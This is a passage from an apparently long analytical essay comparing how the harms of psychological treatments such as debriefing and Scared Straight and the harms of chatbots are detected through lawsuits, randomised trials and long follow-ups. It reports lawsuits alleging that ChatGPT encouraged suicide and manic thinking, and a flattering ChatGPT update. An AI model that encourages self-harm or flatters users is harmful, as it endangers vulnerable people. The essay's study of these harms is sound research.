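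Many more suits followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). Other plaintiffs survived, including a man with bipolar disorder who attempted suicide and says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, 2026). In one week of October, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight state suits are not fully independent, because the same lawyers worked on all of them and reused long passages.

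Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that San Francisco's Superior Court had 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI by 1 December 2026. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* covered the families' appearance in court that autumn, it was still unsettled whether the law can hold the company responsible for the deaths.

### What a court can find out, and what a settlement hides

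A court can order a company to hand over records that it wouldn't give a researcher. These might include the full conversations of the person who died, the results of tests before a release, or an employee's email warning that a new version was too agreeable. The number of flagged messages in the Raine complaint is a small example. If the number is accurate, OpenAI's software had detected signs of danger, and an audit with simulated patients can't explain why the conversations went on.

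Chatbot plaintiffs also have better evidence than most of the former patients did, because their conversations are usually recorded. Session recordings were decisive in a recent Italian case that Radcliffe and Patihis describe. An EMDR therapist had recorded the sessions, so memory experts could identify the suggestions that produced a patient's false memories of sexual abuse. The court found the therapist guilty of unintentionally causing serious psychological injury.

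Courts are much worse at detecting small increases in a common problem. In most American civil cases the plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose that using a chatbot multiplies the rate of some illness by R. If nothing else is known about a user who falls ill, and the chatbot does not merely bring forward illnesses that would have happened later, then

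probability that the chatbot caused the illness = (R − 1) / R

This probability is above one half only if R is greater than 2. In the earlier example, chatbots raised the rate of first psychotic episodes by 10%, so R is 1.1 and the probability for any one patient is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If all 247,500 people who fell ill in a year sued on the statistics alone, they would all lose, even though chatbots had made 22,500 of them ill. A plaintiff needs evidence beyond the statistics, such as a transcript in which the chatbot talks him out of seeing a doctor.

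A jury that reads a disturbing transcript may conclude that the chatbot caused a death that would have happened anyway. Lawyers also choose cases with sympathetic victims and clear records, so court cases are a poor guide to which harms are most common.

If the parties settle before a trial, most of what a lawsuit could reveal never becomes public. The Garcia case settled without a verdict on whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and the companies never had to explain their internal decisions to a jury. Hospitals could at least see from the Burgus family's $10.6 million settlement what such treatment might cost them. The Character.AI terms are undisclosed, so other developers can't use them to estimate what a similar case might cost.

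Families have good reasons to settle, including the money and not having to hear their child's last messages read out in court. Companies can also change their products without a verdict. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit, though both were also under pressure from politicians and the press.

But fear of another lawsuit pushes companies toward whatever is easiest to defend, which may not be what helps users most. Michael Yapko, an early critic of recovered-memory therapy, told Psychotherapy Networker that therapists now call almost any method "empirically supported" to protect themselves. A chatbot company can protect itself by having its product mention a crisis line at every sign of distress, even when a trauma patient is working through an exposure exercise.

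## Randomised trials and long follow-ups of therapies: debriefing, Scared Straight and a false alarm

A large enough randomised trial can detect a modest rise in a common problem that a court would miss. Trials turned official opinion against debriefing, a single session held after a traumatic event. There is good evidence that debriefing doesn't help, but the evidence that it does harm is weaker than its place on Lilienfeld's list suggests.

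### One session for everyone

*Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) traces debriefing to the First World War, when commanders gathered their men after a battle to share stories of it, partly to keep up morale. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist who had been a firefighter, thought that emergency crews suffered much the same strain as soldiers. In 1983 he published a version for these crews, called critical incident stress debriefing.

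The crew meets once, usually one to three days after the event, for one to three hours. A mental health professional and a trained colleague from the same line of work lead the session through seven phases. After introductions, the members say what happened, what they thought at the time and what was worst about it, and then describe any symptoms they have had since. The leaders explain that such reactions are normal, suggest ways of coping, and finish by answering questions and telling people where to get more help.

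The idea was plausible, because someone who takes his nightmares as a sign of going mad may well do worse than someone who knows that his colleagues have them too. But debriefers offered the session to everyone who had been through the event, without first finding out who needed help (Qi, Gevonden and Shalev, 2016, *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*). Many of those people would have recovered anyway.

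During the 1980s and 1990s debriefing spread to soldiers and hospital staff, and then to burns patients, crime victims and women who had just given birth. Mitchell had designed it as a meeting for colleagues who had gone through the same event, but burns patients got a private talk, sometimes with a partner present.

### Two hospital trials

The psychiatrist Jonathan Bisson learned about debriefing while planning psychological support for British soldiers in the Gulf War. He used it in his own practice and then decided to test it, he recalls in his thesis, *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* (Bisson, 2000). The trial began at a burns unit in South Wales in November 1993.

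For *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (1997), Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues recruited 133 adults, gave them questionnaires, and then randomly assigned them to debriefing or no treatment. An assessor who didn't know who had been debriefed interviewed 110 of them three and 13 months later. At 13 months, 16 of the debriefed patients (26%) had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with four of the controls (9%). At face value, that is one extra case for about every six people debriefed.

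But the debriefed patients had more severe burns and were more distressed before the debriefing, an imbalance that chance can easily produce in a trial this small. When Bisson adjusted for these differences, burn size and initial depression predicted a bad outcome, and debriefing no longer explained a significant part of the difference. Debriefing may still have done harm, since an analysis of about a hundred patients could miss a real effect, but the gap between 26% and 9% is not a reliable measure of it.

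The other long follow-up, *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000), studied 106 people in Oxford who had been admitted to hospital after road accidents. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group an hour-long session, mostly within two days of the accident. Patients went over the accident in detail, were encouraged to express emotion, and were told that talking about it was better than suppressing it. Four months later there was no sign that this had helped.

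Three years later the team could reach only 61 of the 106. The 30 debriefed patients were worse off than the 31 controls in several ways, including general psychiatric symptoms, pain and money troubles. The two groups' post-traumatic symptoms did not differ significantly overall, but they did differ among the patients who had been most troubled by intrusive memories just after the accident. In that subgroup, the controls recovered to about the same level as everyone else, but the debriefed patients still had symptoms. Judging by the percentages in the paper, the subgroup included eight debriefed patients and nine controls.

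Again the debriefed group had worse injuries, this time to their arms and legs. After the researchers adjusted for injuries, the differences in psychiatric symptoms became borderline, while those in pain and everyday functioning remained. The physical results are rather suspicious, though. After three years, one in five debriefed patients reported major health problems, compared with one in 31 of the controls. Distress can make pain worse, but it is hard to see how an hour's conversation could affect physical recovery so much. The injury scores may have been too crude to correct for the difference in injuries between the groups.

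Mayou and colleagues suggested that going over the accident so early might interrupt normal recovery, or that the advice to talk led patients to brood. A later trial gives this some support. In *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (2006), researchers assigned 236 survivors to a session for venting emotion, an educational session or nothing. Symptoms fell similarly in all three groups. But among people who were highly agitated at the start, those who vented had more post-traumatic symptoms at six weeks than the controls. So two trials suggest that debriefing was bad for the people who were in the worst state to begin with.

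### The reviews and the guidelines

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, first reviewed debriefing in 1997 and found no support for it. A later version, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* by Rose, Bisson and colleagues, covered 15 trials, most of poor quality. In these trials, debriefing did not prevent the disorder or reduce distress. Between six and 13 months afterwards, symptoms were slightly worse in the debriefed groups, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the margin of error only just excluded zero.

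The review's most notable result is an odds ratio of 2.51 for having the disorder a year later. If a share p of a group has a disorder, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. Suppose 9% of people would have the disorder without debriefing. Their odds are 0.09/0.91, or about 0.099. Multiplying by 2.51 gives odds of 0.248, or a risk of about 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.24 to 5.09, which on the same assumption corresponds to a risk of 11% to 33% with debriefing.

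The 2.51 comes from a single trial, not an average over 15. That trial is probably the burns trial, in which case the unequal burns affect the figure too.

The reviewers concluded that "compulsory debriefing of victims of trauma should cease". That was reasonable even without proof of harm, because some employers and hospitals were putting distressed people through a session that had failed to help in trial after trial, and the few signs of a lasting effect suggested harm.

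Qi and colleagues report that most guidelines changed after the first Cochrane review. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) concluded in 2005 that a single session "may be at best ineffective", and by 2018 it was telling clinicians not to offer debriefing at all. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Bandelow, 2026) summarises an international guideline that gives debriefing its strongest negative grade. The usual advice now is to offer practical support at first, check on people later, and treat those whose symptoms persist.

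Debriefing had therefore been used for about 14 years before controlled evidence suggested that it might harm people, and for 22 before NICE advised against it. The fall in use is harder to date. Newswise's *Blanket support for trauma victims not best way to prevent PTSD* reports Roberts, who led a later Cochrane review, as saying that many professionals had stopped debriefing because of the research, but this is an impression rather than a count.

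### Did the trials test the wrong thing?

Defenders of debriefing objected that the hospital trials had not tested Mitchell's method. They said the sessions were too short, came too soon and probed for too much detail, and that the people leading them often lacked training. Their main objection was that the patients were injured individuals rather than crews who worked together. NICE acknowledged in 2005 that no trial of the original group method had met its standards, and Mayou and colleagues had said that their findings did not extend to groups.

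Stileman and Jones therefore pooled 21 studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work, with 3,744 participants in all. The table gives the average difference in post-traumatic symptoms, in standard deviations. A negative number means symptoms were lower with debriefing.

| Kind of study | Studies | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, no control group | 4 | −1.78 | −2.93 to −0.64 |
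| Control group, not randomised | 12 | −0.19 | −0.45 to 0.06 |
| Randomised trial | 5 | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.10 |

The first row shows the very large improvement a debriefer sees after the session, whether or not the session caused it. The last row compares debriefed people with similar people who had no debriefing, or in some trials only a talk about stress, and shows almost no benefit. Stileman and Jones sensibly dropped the uncontrolled studies, and the remaining 17 averaged −0.11, which was not significantly different from zero.

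They did find a small, significant benefit when they looked only at single-session debriefing. But this was one of about a dozen comparisons, and if debriefing made no difference, 12 independent comparisons would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one "significant" result. There were only two multiple-session studies, and their results were worse. One of them tested debriefing on researchers who had interviewed children in Uganda about violence, and who had shown no sign of unusual distress before the debriefing.

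Stileman and Jones conclude that Cochrane's verdict, that debriefing is "either equivalent to, or worse than" the alternatives, may have been premature, but their own average is compatible with "equivalent". Nearly everyone in the five randomised trials was a soldier, and one trial assigned whole platoons, so these trials largely answer the objection about individuals. The results suggest that debriefing a work group neither eases nor worsens post-traumatic symptoms much. It may have other benefits, such as the lower alcohol use seen in one small trial of emergency workers.

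The defenders of debriefing are more convincing when they argue that its bad reputation may prevent the trials that could correct it. Because so many people now believe that debriefing is harmful, researchers have trouble getting funding and ethical approval to study it, and only seven of the 21 studies appeared after 2002.

Some organisations stopped debriefing staff, while others continued under other names, such as "Powerful Event Group Support". *Evidenced Interventions Supporting the Psychological Wellbeing of Disaster Workers* (Deans and Carter, 2025) describes a study of 55 emergency workers after a terrorist attack in Germany, 37 of whom went through critical incident stress debriefing. Four months later, those 37 were more depressed than the rest. Nobody had measured their mood beforehand, so perhaps the worst affected people were the most likely to attend.

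### Scared Straight

Scared Straight has a clearer record. In the 1970s, men serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began shouting at visiting teenagers about rape and murder in prison, to scare them away from crime. A 1978 television documentary followed 17 of these teenagers and reported that 16 were still out of trouble three months later. The film won an Academy Award, and other states copied the programme.

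The criminologist James Finckenauer published a trial of the New Jersey programme in 1982. Over six months, 19 of the 46 teenagers who visited the prison (41%) committed a new offence, compared with four of the 35 who did not (11%). Since 31 of 35 teenagers stayed out of trouble without a visit, the documentary's 16 out of 17 was unremarkable. The trial was small, and some of the agencies that referred the teenagers did not follow the random assignment, so the true effect was probably less extreme.

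Other trials found effects in the same direction, however. Lilienfeld cited a meta-analysis in which these programmes multiplied the odds of offending by 1.6 to 1.7. If 30% of a group would have offended anyway, an odds ratio of 1.65 raises that to about 41%, or roughly one extra offender for every nine teenagers who visit a prison. No parent or prison officer could have noticed this by watching, because most of the teenagers would still have stayed out of trouble, and those who didn't were the sort people expected to offend.

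Nobody is sure why the visits backfire. Some boys may have wanted to show that they weren't scared, and others may have admired the prisoners.

In 2011, almost thirty years after Finckenauer's results, the American channel A&E launched *Beyond Scared Straight*, a series that ran for several years. Television producers favour what is exciting to watch, and a teenager crying in front of a murderer is exciting whether or not he later commits a crime. The psychologist Yevgeny Botanov cites the Scared Straight television programme in the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* (2021) as an example of how easily people can still come across discredited treatments.

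### Harm that took thirty years to appear

Finckenauer needed only six months of follow-up because arrests come quickly. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts around 1940, shows how much longer a follow-up may need to be. Researchers paired similar boys who seemed at risk of delinquency and randomly chose one from each pair to get help. Counsellors supported these boys for about five years, and some of the boys also went to summer camps. The first evaluation, published in 1951, found little difference between the groups.

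The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men some thirty years after the programme ended. Duggan, Parry and colleagues (2014) summarise the results in *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*. In 59% of the pairs, the two men's outcomes did not differ. In the rest, the man who had received the help tended to be worse off. The treated men had more alcoholism, mental illness and repeat offending, held lower-status jobs and died earlier. Yet the boys and their parents had told the counsellors how much they appreciated them.

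The boys who got the most help did worst, which McCord took as a sign that the help had caused the harm. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, since counsellors may have spent more time on boys who were already in more trouble. Suggested explanations are that boys at the summer camps encouraged each other's bad behaviour, or that counsellors raised the boys' hopes and then disappointed them by leaving. Neither is proven, so the study gives strong reason to believe the programme did harm but little indication of which part to avoid.

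### The trial that stopped early

A trial can also expose harm during treatment if someone keeps track of harmful events. In 2012 a committee was monitoring a British trial of a treatment for people with personality disorders. The treatment combined education about the disorder with problem-solving training. Unlike the researchers, the committee could see which group each patient was in, and it noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts among the treated patients. A second committee could not rule out the treatment as the cause, and stopped both recruitment and treatment. Duggan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the trial, believe this had never happened before in a British trial of a psychological therapy.

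The excess may have been real, but a trial can also produce a false one if harms are recorded more thoroughly in one arm than in the other. In a trial of family therapy for teenagers who used drugs, participants volunteered only 30% of adverse events, while structured interviews brought the share up to 70%. Suppose 20 people in each arm of a trial take an overdose. If therapists ask their patients about overdoses every week and nobody asks the controls, the records might show 14 overdoses in the therapy arm and six in the control arm. For a fair comparison, researchers need to ask both groups the same questions equally often.

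Few trials recorded adverse events. Duggan and colleagues reviewed 82 trials of various treatments that the main British public funder supported between 1995 and 2013. None of the 14 completed psychological trials mentioned an adverse event in its final report. One trial's plan stated that no adverse events "will be recorded or reported in this study".

When researchers did plan to record adverse events in psychological trials, they often copied the list from drug research. About 39% of those plans included birth defects, which psychological treatment is unlikely to cause, while only a few mentioned self-harm or distress.

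Reporting has improved since then. A review cited in *No pain, no gain revisited* found information on adverse events in 28 of 132 psychological trials (21%), and a more recent one found explicit reports of harmful events in 60% of published trials that had registered their plans in advance. But harm monitoring was still limited in the 22 studies collected for *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people* (Sweetmore, Singleton and colleagues, 2026), even though all of them dealt with self-harm.

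### Mindfulness lessons and the pupils who did worse

One of the British studies in that collection sent letters inviting patients who had recently harmed themselves to see their family doctor. Among the 1,932 patients, the letters made no clear difference to how many harmed themselves again. But patients who had harmed themselves for the first time seemed to do worse if they got a letter.

MYRIAD, a trial of mindfulness lessons in British schools, raised the same worry. Mindfulness is the practice of paying calm attention to the present moment, and many schools had taken it up in the hope of preventing depression. The trial assigned about 85 schools, with more than 8,000 pupils aged 11 to 13, either to a course of ten mindfulness lessons or to their usual teaching on social and emotional skills. The main results, published in 2022, showed that a year after the lessons, the pupils who had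 taken them were no less at risk of depression and no happier than the others. Pupils who had more mental health problems at the start seemed to do slightly worse with the lessons than without them.

These differences were small, and most pupils hardly practised at home, so MYRIAD is much better evidence that the course was useless as schools taught it than that mindfulness is dangerous. As in the debriefing trials, everyone received the same treatment, and the people who may have suffered from it were already struggling.

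### A false alarm about grief

In 2000 the psychologist Robert Neimeyer claimed in an article that 38% of people who received grief counselling would have done better without it. For people with ordinary grief, the share was supposedly close to half. Other writers repeated the claim, and Lilienfeld listed counselling for normal bereavement among the probably harmful treatments.

The 38% figure came from an unpublished doctoral dissertation by Barry Fortner. He had pooled trials of grief counselling and applied a little-known statistic for "treatment-induced deterioration", which had never been peer reviewed. The psychologists Dale Larson and William Hoyt traced the claim to the dissertation and published a rebuttal in 2007, within months of Lilienfeld's list. Independent experts then examined the method and agreed that it was badly flawed and that the claim had no valid basis.

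Such a number should arouse suspicion, because no trial shows how the same client would have done both with and without counselling.

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, that they follow the usual bell curve, and that counselling raises the average by 2 points. Let r be the correlation between how well a person would do with counselling and how well the same person would do without it. If the individual effects also follow a bell curve, then

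share harmed = Φ(−2 / (10 × √(2 × (1 − r))))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Correlation r | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0 | 44% |

The trial's data would look the same in every row, and nobody can observe r, so the scores alone can't show which row is true. Everyone gains 2 points if r is 1, but a third of the clients are harmed if r is 0.9, some of them seriously. Researchers can reasonably look for a wider spread of scores among treated clients, or for harm in a group they named in advance, but neither would justify a precise figure such as 38%.

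Nobody refuted the claim for seven years, mainly because the people who repeated it had not checked the dissertation. Evidence of harm deserves the same scrutiny as evidence of benefit, because a false alarm can scare people away from a treatment that would have helped them.

### Rechecking Lilienfeld's list

Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, scrutinised much of the list in this way. They collected every randomised trial they could find of the listed treatments, more than 70, and extracted over 500 statistical tests. For each treatment, they checked whether researchers had reported the statistics correctly and whether the trials were large enough to detect a plausible effect. They also checked whether significant results were suspiciously common for trials of that size, and whether the evidence favoured harm, benefit or no effect.

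In Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful*, the team wrote that researchers in this literature had reported fewer than 20% of their statistics in enough detail to be verified. Most trials had also compared the treatment with no treatment, which makes a treatment look better, so doing worse even on that comparison is a bad result.

| Practice | What the recheck suggested |
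|---|---|
| Debriefing | Harm likely |
| Scared Straight | Harm likely |
| DARE | Harm unlikely, no evidence of benefit |
| Grief counselling | Harm unlikely, probably helpful |
| Boot camps | Too little data to judge |

The least favourable results from each trial suggest that debriefing and Scared Straight could do substantial harm, according to the University of Kansas. The checks were ambiguous for most of the other treatments. Williams and colleagues argue that therapists should not keep using these without better evidence that they help. That is sensible, since even a harmless programme takes up money and time. DARE, for example, has had budgets in the millions and reached schools around the world, apparently with little effect.

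Rechecking published statistics can't correct flaws in the trials that produced them. If the debriefed patients in South Wales and Oxford did worse because they had worse injuries, every later analysis that includes those trials repeats the error. Williams and colleagues considered debriefing and Scared Straight together, but the case against Scared Straight is stronger. Its trials measured offending, which does not depend on how participants feel about the programme, and the evidence of harm did not come mainly from two small trials with the same flaw, as it did for debriefing.

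## Randomised trials of chatbots, and whether a result outlives the version tested

Debriefing had been in use for ten years before Bisson's trial began. Chatbots were tested much sooner, and by October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, researchers were randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a comparison group. But debriefing had changed little by the time its trial results came out, whereas the version of a chatbot tested in a trial may no longer be available by then.

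### Four weeks with GPT-4o

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran one of the largest trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

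On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial did not estimate U, how people would have fared without one. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Comparisons between the groups are better evidence, and the differences were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used voice finished 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people who typed. People assigned personal topics finished 0.03 points higher than those who could choose any topic. These results may still be biased, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, and people who used voice spent longer with it. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can create or hide a difference.

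The most worrying result is that the heaviest users were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But nobody assigned them to heavy use. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps but can't account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then talked to ChatGPT every evening.

The results cover only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The rest dropped out or broke the rules, for example by skipping the daily conversation three days in a row. The results therefore leave out anyone who stopped because the chatbot upset them, just as a final survey misses therapy clients who leave early. The average participant used ChatGPT for little more than five minutes a day, so the trial provides almost no evidence about people who talk to it for hours at night.

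### Friendliness as a dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested a single behaviour, "relationship-seeking", instead of a product. Relationship-seeking includes joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest in the user.

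A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team trained a further list of numbers, v, that makes replies warmer when added to the activations:

new activations = old activations + λv

The number λ sets how warm the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The team used five values of λ on Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download and alter.

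In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their own lives and the other half government policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions about their wellbeing a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, perhaps because people found the warmest version overdone.

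None of this made a measurable difference to their mental health. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a very small average effect. People who discussed their own lives ended 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that these people missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed, because the policy group did better than people who had only one session. That comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the different trials.

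Kirk and colleagues also report a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want it more while liking it less. The harm here is a pattern in people's ratings rather than an illness. The statistical test was one-sided, so it looked only for an increase, and its p-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test.

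### Chatbots built to treat people

Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots have mostly looked for benefits. The best-known trial tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues modelled on good therapeutic practice. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report assigning 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list.

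According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These percentages measure change from the start of the trial, so they include any recovery that would have happened without Therabot. Users also improved more than people on a waiting list on all three measures, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported. This is evidence of benefit, but people on the waiting list were given nothing, so the trial can't show whether Therabot's therapeutic training mattered or whether any friendly chatbot would have helped as much. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) piloted a design that could test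 this, with 185 adults split between a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and questionnaires alone.

A 2026 trial in distressed university students used a harder comparison, face-to-face group therapy. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reported that after 12 weeks, students using a conversational AI platform were less anxious than those in group therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reported that the investigators still thought such a tool was best used alongside other care or as an early intervention.

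*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial of 400 Americans from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby. Half got a maternal health chatbot and half got a children's book every month. After a year, the groups' anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.96, and their depression scores were about as close. So the chatbot was no better than the books, but it did no large average harm either. People who used the chatbot more were more anxious, which may only mean that anxious parents ask more questions.

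*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, also found mixed results, with no effect on anxiety across eight trials but a reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations across ten.

### Two weeks without AI

It is getting hard to find a group of people who don't use chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, therefore paid regular ChatGPT users to stop. They randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

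The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations and reported seeing more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. A few said they had started asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally get from a chatbot.

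Of these trials, this one comes closest to measuring T − U for people who already use chatbots daily, but its evidence is fairly weak. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for a single day. In the two-week group, 86% finished, compared with 74% in the other group. The researchers also designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and when a trial finds a significant effect much smaller than the one it was designed to detect, the estimate is often too large.

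Whether a chatbot makes someone lonelier probably depends on what it replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling. In another, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

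There are longer studies, but they did not randomly assign participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later, when only 439 replied. It links lasting use of AI companions to lower wellbeing, but people whose lives are going badly may also be more likely to keep using them.

The trials show no sign of average harm as large as Scared Straight's, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people or harm that takes more than a few weeks to develop.

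### How long the tested version lasts

| Trial | Data collection | Publication | Start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and cold versions of Llama (Kirk and colleagues) | 4 April to 25 June 2025 | December 2025 | 8 months |
| Two weeks without AI (Zhao and colleagues) | 6 May to 7 July 2026 | November 2026 | 6 months |
| Maternal health chatbot (Yesil) | October 2023 to December 2025 | By November 2026 | About 3 years |

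Commercial models don't last long by comparison. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) lists developers' release and retirement dates. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it on 28 October 2025, after 16 months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its retirement for 11 December 2026, also after 16 months. A month-long trial that starts soon after a release can report before the model is retired, but a year-long one will usually report too late. If Kirk and colleagues had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the dates in the table, Anthropic would have retired it more than a month before they published.

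Wolfrath and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 uses of specific models. In 2.9% of them, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared. In 41.6%, the developer had retired it or was due to retire it within two years of publication. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after its retirement.

Randomised trials tend to test older models than most research does. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 medical publications, most of them about tasks such as diagnosis, and found only 84 randomised trials. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Only half of the trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version.

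Many researchers seem to have chosen an old model in the first place, so slow research and publication may not be the main reason the trials lag behind. In 62% of the trials, the model came from a family that its developer had stopped updating. The trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 of them. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a wider set of model evaluations. Among journal articles that appeared after a newer model had replaced the one they tested, 81% were already out of date when the journal received them. Faster peer review would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

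Retirement dates also make results look more durable than they are, because a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Fang and colleagues published their results on 25 March 2025. A month later OpenAI released its excessively flattering update to ChatGPT, which their trial had not tested. In August 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reported further findings from a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same nine groups, apparently the one Fang and colleagues had reported.

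### What carries over to the next version

The harm from an interaction pattern depends, like that from any bad reply, on how often it appears and how much risk it adds each time. An update can change the frequency overnight. The added risk depends largely on how people react, and people change more slowly. Suppose an audit finds flattery in 10% of conversations about quarrels, and a trial finds that flattery stops 2 in every 100 people from making peace who otherwise would have. Then flattery prevents a reconciliation in 0.2% of these conversations. If the next version flatters people in only 4% of them, a fresh audit is enough to lower the estimate to 0.08%, without a new trial. (These numbers are invented.)

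Kirk and colleagues' design suits this approach because they varied the dose of one behaviour. They also scored 100 existing models for relationship-seeking on a common set of prompts, and the median model released in 2025 behaved like their Llama at a dose of about 0.28. Anyone could score a new model this way. If its behaviour matched a dose of 0.5, the trial results would predict stronger attachment.

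That prediction assumes that people respond to a warm Llama as they would to an equally warm newer model. Llama-3.1-70B is much smaller than the leading models, so its warmth may have been less convincing. Evidence about a pattern is more dependable when different teams find similar effects with different models and designs. For instance, Cheng and colleagues found that a single flattering exchange made people less willing to repair a relationship. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a longer experiment by Ibrahim and others, in which repeated exposure to flattering advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

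A rate of harm measured in one version of a chatbot doesn't carry over to the next, because it combines how often the chatbot behaves harmfully with how much risk that behaviour adds. A reassuring result doesn't carry over either. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on mental health from their versions of Llama, but a company can't use that as evidence that its next model is safe.

Researchers can rerun the same test on each new version. Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each of the 981 people who completed their study, about $98,000 in total, which a large AI company could easily afford for every major release. Time is the bigger obstacle, because OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, before a four-week trial could have finished.

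Therapy researchers have less of this problem because a manual can specify what the therapist should do in each session, and they can check recordings to see whether she did it. Finckenauer's 1982 results were still relevant to the prison visits that A&E televised in 2011, because prisoners were still shouting at teenagers. But manuals keep a treatment only roughly constant. Debriefing, for example, was first used with crews and later with individual patients.

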